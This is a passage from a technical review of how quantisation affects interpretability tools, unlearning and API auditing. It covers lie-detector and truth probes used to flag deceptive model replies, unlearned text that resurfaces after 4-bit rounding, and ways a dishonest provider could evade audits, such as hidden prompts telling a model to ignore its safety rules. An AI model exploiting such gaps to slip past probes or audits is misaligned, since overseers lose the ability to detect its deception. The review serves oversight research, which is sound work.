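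Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the features that pruning destroys matter less to the model's answers. They removed features one at a time and measured how much the output probabilities changed, using 100 features with a close match in the pruned model and 100 with a poor match. The average effects of the two groups differed by at most 1.2%, which they interpret as evidence that the features pruning destroys are just as important as those that survive.

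That conclusion may not be safe. To remove a feature, they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, then compared the result with the untouched model. The SAEs, which they trained themselves, left 36–41% of the variance unexplained in the unpruned models. Reconstruction error, which is the same whichever feature is removed, could therefore account for most of the measured change. Using the full reconstruction as the baseline would isolate the effect of removing the feature.

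### Neuron counts

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, studied neurons instead of SAE features. They ran six models, each with about 3 to 7 billion parameters, at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision, using the quantisers built into a popular software library, and examined the first, middle and last layers.

Singh and Sajjad first counted dead neurons, whose values stay at or near zero on every text. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead in 16 bits, 23.45% in 8 bits and 23.43% in 4 bits. The other models were equally stable. In five of the models, they then used a gradient-based method to count salient neurons, the ones that contribute most to an answer. From 16 bits to 4 bits, the count rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 and fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. The number of redundant pairs, neurons whose values are highly correlated,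 fell in Phi-2 and rose slightly in Llama-2-7B. They saw no change drastic enough to discourage the use of quantisation.

This doesn't contradict Duan's results, because the number of salient neurons can stay the same while different neurons become salient. If all of them were different after quantisation, a description of the original neurons would be useless. Mistral-7B had almost the same number of salient neurons in 16 bits (1,487) as in 8 (1,479), but the number in the first layer fell from 513 to 444 and the number in the middle layer rose from 936 to 993, which suggests that some of the neurons changed. To find out whether particular neurons keep their roles, researchers would have to follow each one, as Duan did with features.

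### Disagreement between SAEs

A feature may be hard to find again even without quantisation. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random seeds.

Borobia and colleagues trained several SAEs on each model with different random seeds. They counted two features as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. Only 1.1–3.9% of features had a match in an SAE trained with another seed.

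By comparison, when Borobia and colleagues trained one SAE on the original Gemma 3 1B and another on a version with 30% of its weights removed, 52–67% of features matched, depending on the pruning method. They conclude that their measurements reflect real effects of pruning rather than randomness in SAE training. But they used the same seed for both SAEs, so both probably started from the same random weights. If so, much of the agreement may come from that shared starting point, since changing the seed evidently altered the learned features far more than removing 30% of the model's weights did.

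These percentages can't be compared directly with Duan's survival rates, because Borobia and colleagues compared the directions of features in two SAEs, while Duan compared the strengths of each feature in one. They do show why it was sensible for Duan to freeze the SAE. Training a new one on the 6-bit model with a new seed would have made nearly every feature seem to vanish, even if quantisation had done no harm.

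Quantisation to 8 bits may leave an SAE feature almost unchanged. But if another SAE trained on the same model with a different random seed doesn't contain that feature, it may be a product of one training run rather than a natural unit of the model's computation.

### A fingerprint in the activations

Quantisation leaves a clear trace in a model's activations even when it hardly affects the model's answers. Izawa and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B in 16 bits and in 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ versions. They gave all three versions of each model the same prompts and trained a linear probe to identify the version from the residual stream at the last prompt token. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

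The probe did no better than guessing at the embedding layer, which was not quantised. Its accuracy was close to 100% immediately after the first quantised layer and stayed above 80% through the last layer. The lengths of the activation vectors gave at most about 60% accuracy, while their directions alone were as informative as the full vectors.

The versions were much harder to tell apart from their generated text. Izawa and colleagues had each version answer 3,000 questions, fed the answers to the 16-bit model and trained another probe on the resulting activations. The probe correctly identified which version had written an answer just under 40% of the time. For Gemma-3-27B, it recognised 48% of the 4-bit answers but only 30% of the 8-bit ones.

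The almost perfect result is compatible with Duan's finding that 99% of Gemma-2-2B's features survive at 8 bits, because a probe can detect changes far too small to matter for any one feature. Khatri found that numerical noise from batching doesn't push activations in a consistent direction, but quantisation makes the same errors in the same weights on every prompt, so part of its effect is consistent. A probe can combine these tiny shifts across thousands of entries. Suppose each of the 4,096 entries in a Llama-3.1-8B activation vector shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation. If the entries varied independently, the averages for the two versions would be 0.1 × √4096 = 6.4 standard deviations apart along the direction that best separates them, enough to tell the versions apart almost perfectly. Correlation isn't affected by constant shifts like these.

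The fingerprint therefore shows that quantised activations are different, but not that they are worse or that the features have changed meaning. The difference matters in experiments that mix the two versions. If a researcher takes honest answers from a 16-bit model and deceptive ones from a 4-bit model, a probe can separate them perfectly without detecting anything about deception.

Izawa and colleagues also examined whether models can report their own quantisation. Their paper's title refers to anosognosia, in which people with brain damage are unaware of their impairment. They asked each model whether anything had modified it, whether it was quantised and how many bits its weights had, using 240 versions of each question. The answers showed no consistent relation to the truth. Even the 16-bit models often got their own state wrong, and including an example of the model's own writing in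 the conversation didn't help.

The activations contained information about the number of bits, so a single LoRA adapter was trained on all three versions of a model to state how many bits each used. It was more than 90% accurate within about 600 training steps and eventually reached 100% on new wordings of the question. When the training was repeated with three identical 16-bit copies, accuracy stayed at chance, which confirms that the adapter had been using differences between the versions.

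However, the adapter had not learned a general way to recognise quantisation. With models quantised by AWQ or round-to-nearest, it reported every 8-bit model as 16-bit. Its accuracy also dropped sharply when GPTQ used groups of 64 or 256 weights instead of the 128 used in training. Each quantiser seems to leave its own pattern of errors. Izawa and colleagues trained their linear probes only on GPTQ models, so it is unclear whether the probes would transfer any better.

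### How much of the damage reaches the output

When some of a network's components are damaged, the rest can partly compensate, which is another reason output scores can hide internal changes. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues measured how this compensation varies with model size.

Like He and colleagues, they used the two-name task called indirect-object identification. In the models they studied, retrieval heads find the correct name earlier in the text and raise its logit. Copy-suppression heads then lower the logit of whichever name the model is about to predict. If quantisation weakens the retrieval heads, the copy-suppression heads receive a weaker signal and lower the logit by less. Other heads and MLPs may also contribute more.

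Gupta and colleagues separate the damage from the repair with a simple sum. Let D be the amount by which the damaged heads' direct contribution falls, measured as a difference between the logits of the two names. Let H be the fall in the model's final logit difference. Then

H = D − R − B − N

where R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the change in the contributions of all other components, and N is a usually small correction for the final normalisation. When they quantised ten retrieval heads of Pythia-410M to 4 bits, with a deliberately poor choice of scale, the heads lost 1.70 logits but the final difference fell by only 0.54. The rest of the network made up for the other 1.16.

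Larger models compensated less. With a better choice of scale, the share of the damage that reached the output, H/D, was 0.55 in Pythia-410M and 0.91 in Pythia-12B, though it didn't rise steadily at the sizes in between. In the OPT family, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion. This is partly because larger Pythia models use less copy suppression, so there is less of it to remove. Copy suppression lowers the logit difference by about 25% of its final value in Pythia-410M, but only about 5% in Pythia-12B.

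Output tests may therefore understate internal damage more in small models than in large ones. Most detailed studies of quantised features, including Duan's, use small models. Stable answers from a small model with damaged features don't show that a larger model's answers would be equally stable.

The paper's evidence on quantisation doesn't fully support its title. Gupta and colleagues tested one task and quantised only the retrieval heads, whereas a real quantiser would also round the copy-suppression heads. They also aimed for a similar amount of damage in every model, so their results don't show that quantisation damages larger models more in the first place. In Pythia-2.8B, even quantising 170 heads to 4 bits didn't produce the target damage of half a logit.

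## Which probes, circuits and explanations survive quantisation

Quantisation changes nearly every activation in a model, but an interpretability result may depend on only a few of them, or on a direction that barely changes. Linear probes have worked well in 4-bit models so far. Automated circuit discovery, which looks for much smaller effects, has failed at 8 bits.

### Probes

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) trained probes to predict whether Llama-3-8B had answered a trivia question correctly. It ran the same 500 questions and answers through the model in 16 bits and in NF4, a 4-bit format whose 16 possible values suit the usual bell-shaped distribution of weights. The last-layer activations of the two versions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.98. A probe trained and tested on the 16-bit activations had an AUROC of 0.74, and one trained and tested on the 4-bit activations had an AUROC of 0.72.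 With about 250 test questions, that difference is well within sampling error.

Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.98 differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2, or 20%, of that length. In Khatri's experiments, changing the batch size in BF16 typically moved activations by only about 1%. Information about correctness evidently survived a much larger disturbance than that.

Both probes also did no better than chance when Chauhan applied them to unanswerable questions, with AUROCs of 0.44 for the 4-bit probe and 0.43 for the 16-bit probe. A 16-bit probe on layer 8 instead of layer 32 reached 0.63, so the choice of layer mattered far more than quantisation.

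In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used probes on a model's middle layer as lie detectors. The probes flagged deceptive replies so that a more reliable labeller could check them before they influenced further training. To save memory, the researchers kept the base model's weights in 4 bits. They found that this did not change the detector's AUROC or false-alarm rate compared with BF16 in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

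Training the detectors on a different dataset did much more harm. The false-alarm rate for Qwen models then exceeded 30% at a setting meant to catch 90% of lies.

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained probes inside 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Linear probes separated true answers from false ones with AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000. These scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best of about 30 layers on roughly 80 test answers, and the answers came from benchmarks, not from the models. Aiersilan reports no 16-bit scores for comparison, so the results show that probes can work in a quantised model, but not whether quantisation makes them worse.

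*Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) trained truth probes on the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on a 4-bit AWQ version. For logical statements, the probes' accuracy at each layer was nearly the same whether the model was prompted to answer honestly or deceptively. The 4-bit model could therefore give a false answer while probes on its activations still separated true statements from false ones.

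### Using an old probe on a quantised model

Chauhan and Aiersilan trained each probe on the version of the model they tested it on. Hollinsworth and colleagues apparently did the same, though they don't say so outright. Their results therefore show that a new probe can still find the information after quantisation, but not whether a probe trained on the 16-bit model would work unchanged on the 4-bit one, which someone with an existing monitor needs to know.

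Suppose a probe computes the score w · h + b from an activation vector h, and quantisation changes h to h + e. The score then changes by w · e. Part of this change is the same on every prompt, and the rest varies.

If quantisation shifts every probe score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, because the ranking stays the same, but the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold can. For example, if the scores of truthful replies are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. Raising every score by 0.5 increases that rate to 3.4%. A shift that varies between replies can also change the ranking, and therefore AUROC.

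The indirect evidence on old probes is mixed. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the 50 main directions of the activations in 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap was above 0.8, where 1 means the same set of directions, even for facts that only the 16-bit version got right. A probe that reads one of these directions would probably still work. But the SAE that Duan kept frozen is also a set of old detectors applied to a quantised model, and only 12.4% of its features survived plain rounding of Gemma-2-2B to 4 bits.

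The safest solution is to retrain the probe on the quantised model. If that isn't possible, the user can at least run some labelled examples through the quantised model to measure the probe's error and reset its threshold.

### Circuits

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) treats a model as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to another. It replaces the activation on one edge with the activation from an altered prompt and measures how much the model's output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. It repeats this for each edge, and the remaining edges form the circuit.

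ACDC is slow even on small models. It took 99 minutes on GPT-2 for the two-name task (indirect-object identification), so in *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to speed it up by using 8-bit numbers. The table shows how well each version distinguished the edges of a known circuit from all other edges. The second task was to complete the documentation of a Python function.

| Version of ACDC | AUROC, two-name task | AUROC, Python task |
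|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| All weights and activations in 8 bits | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| PAHQ, with the examined head in 32 bits | 0.96 | 0.89 |

When everything ran in 8 bits, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) performed close to chance. PAHQ (Per Attention Head Quantization) recovered most of the lost accuracy and took only 21 minutes on the indirect object identification task.

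The 8-bit format was FP8 E4M3, which has three fraction bits, so its values between 8 and 16 are 2^(3−3) = 1 apart. If one entry of the residual stream is 10 and a patch adds 0.3, the result rounds back to 10, so the patch has no effect on that entry.

Rounding can also exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch raises the exact value from 10.4 to 10.7, the rounded value rises from 10 to 11, so a change of 0.3 becomes a change of 1. If exact values are spread evenly between whole numbers, a change of 0.3 disappears 70% of the time and becomes 1 the other 30%. ACDC has to detect real effects among these errors, with thresholds as low as 0.001.

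Wang, Yang and colleagues give the right general explanation but get two details of the format wrong. They state that its smallest step is 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016, and that smaller differences become zero. But 2⁻⁶ is the smallest normal number, the smallest stored with full precision. The three fraction bits divide the range from zero to 2⁻⁶ into eight, so the smallest step is 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002. They also write that adding two numbers completely loses the smaller one if their exponents differ by three or more, but the exponents of 8 and 1 differ by three and the format represents their sum, 9, exactly.

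Neither mistake affects the experimental result. The format handles tiny numbers better than the paper suggests, but rounding is still a serious problem for large sums because the gap between adjacent representable values from 8 to 16 is 64 times as large as 2⁻⁶.

It is less clear whether the method recovered because the examined head stayed precise. PAHQ puts the other attention heads in 8 bits, but leaves the MLPs and other non-attention parts in BF16 and converts the heads' results to 32 bits before combining them. Sums in the residual stream are therefore probably much more precise than in the all-8-bit version. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that changed only the examined head's precision. When the researchers used 4 bits instead of 8 in PAHQ, the AUROC on the two-name task fell to 0.61, so one precise head can't compensate for very low precision elsewhere.

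Circuits seem to survive quantisation better in Zhou and colleagues' work, which used GPTQ to quantise only the weights. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts about facts, set the residual stream to zero at one layer and token position at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. The 16-bit and 4-bit versions depended on the same layers and the same token position, the last token of the subject (such as "France" in a question about its capital). This was true even for facts the 4-bit version got wrong.

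They then copied activations from the 16-bit model into the 4-bit model at that token. Doing this in the early layers substantially raised the probability of the correct answer, so the later layers of the 4-bit model could still use the original model's activations. The same repair didn't work at 2 bits, where the pattern of important positions had disappeared and the model's accuracy on these facts was zero.

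The two results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues kept the activations in 16 bits, so small changes could still pass through the network. Their test was also much coarser, because deleting a residual stream vector usually has a far larger effect than patching one edge.

Rounding activations to 8 bits can do more damage than rounding weights to 4 bits. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) tested document-search models that represent documents as vectors. Rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits harmed the search results more than rounding only the weights to 4 bits. Knowing that a model is "8-bit" is therefore little help in predicting whether a circuit can be found in it, unless we also know whether the weights, the activations or both have 8 bits.

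### Maps of what an image classifier used

An attribution map marks the parts of an input that contributed most to a prediction. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compared maps for five image classifiers before and after quantising their weights. The classifiers had to distinguish pizza from steak, or motorbikes from bicycles.

They used two methods that need different levels of access to the network. Grad-CAM uses gradients and activations from a late layer to find important regions of the image. LIME needs only outputs. It alters parts of the image many times, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the results. The table gives the average correlation between the original and quantised networks' maps of important regions.

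| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

The effect of quantisation on the maps depended much more on the network than on the bit width. DenseNet161's maps barely changed even at 4 bits, while EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps at 8 bits had little in common with the originals.

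A map that changes after quantisation can still identify the regions that influence the network. Rabbi and colleagues tested this by removing the regions each map ranked highest and measuring how far the network's confidence fell, then adding them to a blurred image and measuring how far it rose. The quantised networks' maps were generally about as good at finding influential regions as the original maps, although VGG19's LIME maps got somewhat worse at 4 bits. The old and new maps might identify different regions that both networks use. Testing each map on the other network would show whether the networks rely on different evidence, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

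The title's claim of "same predictions" also needs qualifying. The paper reports that accuracy fell only slightly, but it gives no table of accuracies. In one example, EfficientNet-B0 still labelled an image as a bicycle at 8 bits, but its confidence dropped from 0.924 to 0.539, close to an even split between the two classes.

LIME alters images at random, so two runs on the same network can produce different maps. The paper does not compare repeated runs. DenseNet161's near-perfect correlations suggest that this randomness had little effect on that network's maps, but it could explain part of the difference for other networks.

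### Models' explanations of their own answers

A language model can also explain its answers in words. These self-explanations are ordinary outputs, so anyone with black-box access can collect them, but they may not describe how the model produced its answers.

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested six Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using several 8-bit and 4-bit quantisers. In one test of faithfulness, they put a bias in the prompt's examples and checked whether the explanation reflected the bias's influence. Another, CC-SHAP, compared the words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. In a third test, the models rewrote a text to change their own classification of it, and the researchers checked whether the classification changed.

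On average, quantisation reduced faithfulness by up to 3.9% for written explanations and 1.5% for rewritten texts. In a study with 48 participants, ratings of the explanations' coherence and trustworthiness fell by up to 8.5%. Language models used as judges didn't reproduce the participants' ratings, so an automatic evaluation could have missed this loss.

Some results differ sharply from the averages. On one dataset, 90.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's explanations passed the bias test at full precision, but only 41.8% passed with 4-bit GPTQ, compared with 93.0% with 4-bit AWQ. Yet the GPTQ model's CC-SHAP score improved from 0.819 to 0.895. The two tests evidently measure different things, and neither directly identifies the computation that produced the answer. A lower score on either is a good reason to distrust the explanations, but it doesn't show that the model's mechanism has changed.

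### Large margins and small differences

These results suggest that a finding survives quantisation if it depends on a difference that is large compared with the error quantisation adds. A yes-or-no reading that compares a score s with a threshold t can change only if quantisation moves s by at least the margin, |s − t|.

A lie detector with an AUROC above 0.98 mostly deals with scores far from its threshold, whereas ACDC has to detect tiny changes that rounding can erase. Duan's results for SAE features fit this pattern, since the weakest features failed first. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* provides the clearest support. It calculated a "separation ratio" for each combination of model, data and quantiser, and found that fewer search results changed when the ratio was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.90 or stronger for 8-bit activations.

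The score of Chauhan's trivia probe survived quantisation, even though its AUROC of 0.72 means that the two classes overlap heavily. This seems to be an exception, but Chauhan retrained the probe and compared overall scores, so many individual verdicts could have changed in both directions without affecting the AUROC much.

The rule has had little direct testing in language models. None of these studies applied an unchanged probe to the quantised model and recorded how often its classifications flipped at different margins. The probe experiments also quantised only weights, so they don't show how well probes work when activations are in 8 bits as well, the setting in which circuit discovery failed. The main PAHQ experiments used only GPT-2 and smaller models. The rule implies that strong steering-vector effects should survive better than weak ones, but these studies didn't test this.

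### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

Rounding can also erase small differences between two sets of weights. This matters for unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or copyrighted text.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, trained models to forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then quantised them. Models trained with methods that also tried to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The table shows one method's results on the novels, scored by how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the original text, with 100 for a perfect match.

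| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

In the last row, which is a control, quantisation didn't help a model recite novels it had not learned in this training, so the text that reappeared in the second row must still have been recoverable from the unlearned model's weights. GPTQ and AWQ gave similar results to plain rounding on the news articles.

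Quantisation can undo unlearning because unlearning usually changes weights very little. Developers use small training steps and penalise damage to other abilities, so the new weights stay close to the old ones. *QUAIL* (2026) describes the old and new weights collapsing into the same "bucket": if a weight moves by less than half the gap between stored values, the two versions often round to the same number.

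Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with weights that range up to 200 in absolute value. The gap between stored values is 200/8 = 25 at 4 bits and 200/128 = 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight by 1. The change survives quantisation only if it moves the weight across a rounding boundary. If weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between two boundaries, the chance of this is 1/25 = 4% at 4 bits and 1/1.56 = 64% at 8 bits.

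Larger weight changes are harder for quantisation to erase. Zhang and colleagues took larger training steps, but only on the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. The method in the table then scored 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits, but the quantised model lost more of the related knowledge it was supposed to keep.

Newer unlearning methods have made progress. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) introduces one that kept a model's score for reciting the novels below 1 at 4 bits. On questions about the news articles, quantisation raised the score by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the 35.4 of a 4-bit model trained without the articles.

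LoRA adapters may make unlearning more or less robust to quantisation. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that unlearning through LoRA generally held up better at 4 bits. But in *DurableUn* (2026), rounding the adapter's weights to 4 bits brought forgotten content back, and the method that forgot best at full precision was the most fragile. A model with the adapter merged into its weights behaved differently. An auditor therefore needs to know how many bits the final model uses and whether the developer merged the adapter before quantising.

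A developer could pass an audit of the full-precision weights and then deploy a 4-bit copy that reproduces text unlearning was meant to remove. To rule this out, auditors have to test the exact files in use. With open weights, they also have to test the common quantised versions, because any user can make one without special prompts or further training. Customers who use the model through an API may not know which version they are using.

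## Checking which model an API is serving

An API customer chooses a model by name, but the name doesn't fix the weights. The provider can quantise, fine-tune or retire the model, or redirect the name to another one, often without announcing the change. Earlier findings then describe a different system from the one customers now use. This affects black-box audits and attempts to apply results from published weights to a hosted copy. An auditor using an API should therefore first check which model it is serving.

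### Changed and retired models

On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. The company noted the change in its public changelog, and Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected it from outside (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). A researcher who found a circuit in the 7B weights and tested its predictions through that endpoint after the redirect would have been testing a different network.

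Retiring a model can make a study of it impossible to repeat. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that Johnson and Obradovich, who had published a study of text-davinci-003, could no longer resubmit their prompts after OpenAI withdrew the model. Other researchers can still inspect the study's data and code, but nobody can regenerate the data. The 2026 paper has the same problem, because ten of the fifteen models it originally named are no longer available at the endpoint it used.

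*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of language models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of those mentions, the model had a retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) reports that only 14% of mentions of major providers' models give an exact snapshot, so readers often can't tell which version a paper tested.

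Providers also change models by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies for weeks before the company found them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Resellers may also serve a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial services that resell access to closed models, and 187 research papers that had used them. They tested three of these services. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of questions in MedQA, a medical benchmark, through Google's API, but only about 37% through the resellers. Eleven of 24 reseller endpoints also failed a test that identifies models from their replies. A drop in accuracy doesn't prove substitution, because a faulty service could also cause it, but either way the papers may have credited a named model with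 results it didn't produce.

### The statistical problem

A language model's replies vary because of random sampling, so one unexpected reply doesn't show that the API is serving a different model. The auditor has to compare the distributions of replies. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives reply y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the API. The null hypothesis is that P = Q for the prompts the auditor cares about.

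A test's significance level is the probability that it flags an API serving the right model, and is usually 5% or 1%. Its power is the probability that it flags an API serving a different model. An auditor wants high power from few requests, because each request costs money.

Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁵ sequences of 50 tokens. With so many possible replies, two sets of replies sampled from the same model may have none in common, so counting identical replies is little use. A practical test has to reduce each reply, or each pair of replies, to a number.

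### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare replies position by position. For two replies to the same prompt, k is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test measures a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are independent replies from the reference model, z and z′ are independent replies from the API, and E is the average. If both sources have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero. If two reference replies agree at 12 positions on average, two API replies at 14, and a reference reply and an API reply at 10, the distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6.

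Chance alone makes the measured distance differ from zero, so the auditor needs to know how large it gets when nothing has changed. A permutation test can estimate this. The auditor pools the replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a distance as large as the original, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

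Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts, 50-token replies and an average of ten replies per prompt from each source. They compared five Llama and Mistral models with altered versions, including some that stored their weights in fewer bits and others that added a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test's median power, or probability of detecting a difference, was 77.4%, but it was much weaker at telling FP16 from FP32.

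The test also detected fine-tuning of Llama-3 8B more than half the time after 42 training steps on 1,000 examples, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 different models in pairs, the test had 100% power for every pair except some within the Llama family, such as Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, where its power was about 75%.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11 as differing from Meta's weights. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since Together AI's endpoints passed every test even though the company, which Liang co-founded, disclosed that it used quantisation.

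### The rank-based uniformity test

Model equality testing needs several replies to each prompt, and a dishonest provider could notice the repetition. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the API only once and do the repeated sampling on a local copy of the model. Their test has four steps:

1. Send 100 ordinary user prompts to the API, and generate 100 replies to each one locally.
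2. Score every reply with the local model. At each position, sort the vocabulary from most to least probable and take the logarithm of the chosen token's rank. The score is the average of these logarithms, so unusual wording scores higher.
3. Find where the API's reply falls among the 100 local replies to the same prompt.
4. Check whether these 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same.

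For prompt i, the position is

rᵢ = (number of local replies with a lower score + U × number with an equal score) / 100

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API's reply scores higher than 73 local replies and ties with none, rᵢ is 0.73. The fourth step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest position. The sum compares the sorted positions with perfectly even spacing. At the 5% level, the test rejects when ω² is above about 0.46.

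Suppose a substitute model uses slightly more unusual wording, so that its positions spread evenly from 0.1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. With 100 prompts, ω² is about 0.33, which isn't significant, but with 200 prompts it rises to about 0.67 and becomes significant.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that replaced anywhere from none to all of its replies, and averaged the test's power over that range. A test that could not detect the replacements would score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate. Both tests in the table used 100 API requests.

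| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test was better than model equality testing at detecting 4-bit copies, but neither test could reliably detect 8-bit ones. The rank-based test was also better at detecting a completely different model. It scored 0.86 to 0.90 when the provider added a hidden prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, and it detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

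The test requires the claimed model's weights, so it can't check closed models. For those, an auditor can compare a reseller's API with the developer's own. *KBF* (2026) did this using the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint, and found that 7 of 28 endpoints didn't match their references. Outsiders can check the developer's own API this way only by comparing it with its past replies.

### Providers that mix models

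A provider can save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, April 2025) compared methods for detecting this and considered how a dishonest provider might evade them.

| Method | Against an 8-bit copy | How a provider can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the models' texts | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing | Little need to |
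| Ask the model what it is | Reveals the family and developer, but not the precision | Tell the model to claim another identity |
| Run benchmarks | Scores usually too close to tell apart | Send known questions to the real model |
| Model equality testing | Some power for 70B models, little for smaller ones | Replace only 20% of replies |
| Compare log-probabilities with a local copy | The strongest signal of the five | Stop returning log-probabilities |

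Classifiers are much better at recognising entirely different models than 8-bit copies of the same model. In earlier research, they recognised different models with about 98% accuracy. Benchmarks are also poor at detecting 8-bit copies. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on the MMLU knowledge test at full precision and 77.84% in FP8. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can also attribute a low score to that setting.

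When only 20% of replies came from the 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the rest from the original, the power of model equality testing fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the 8-bit version. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median power of 77.4%, but their figure also covers 4-bit and watermarked versions, and neither paper fully explains the gap.

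### Honest noise and large samples

The simplest check would be to set the temperature to 0 and compare the API's output with that of a local copy of the model. Cai and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 prompts, and the API's outputs never exactly matched the local ones. Rounding differences alone can cause this, so a mismatch doesn't show that the provider has changed the model.

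A statistical test gets around this by pooling many small pieces of evidence. Suppose a substitute raises the average score of a token by δ, and scores have a standard deviation of σ. If the scores are independent, the average of n scores has a standard deviation of only σ/√n, so the difference amounts to

δ√n / σ

standard deviations. If δ is 0.05σ, one token is almost useless as evidence, but 10,000 tokens give a difference of 5 standard deviations.

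A difference between model versions that is undetectable in one text can be clear across a thousand. Izawa and colleagues' probe identified which of three versions wrote a text about 40% of the time. At that rate, a probe would be right about 400 times in 1,000, which is 4.5 standard deviations above the 333 expected from guessing.

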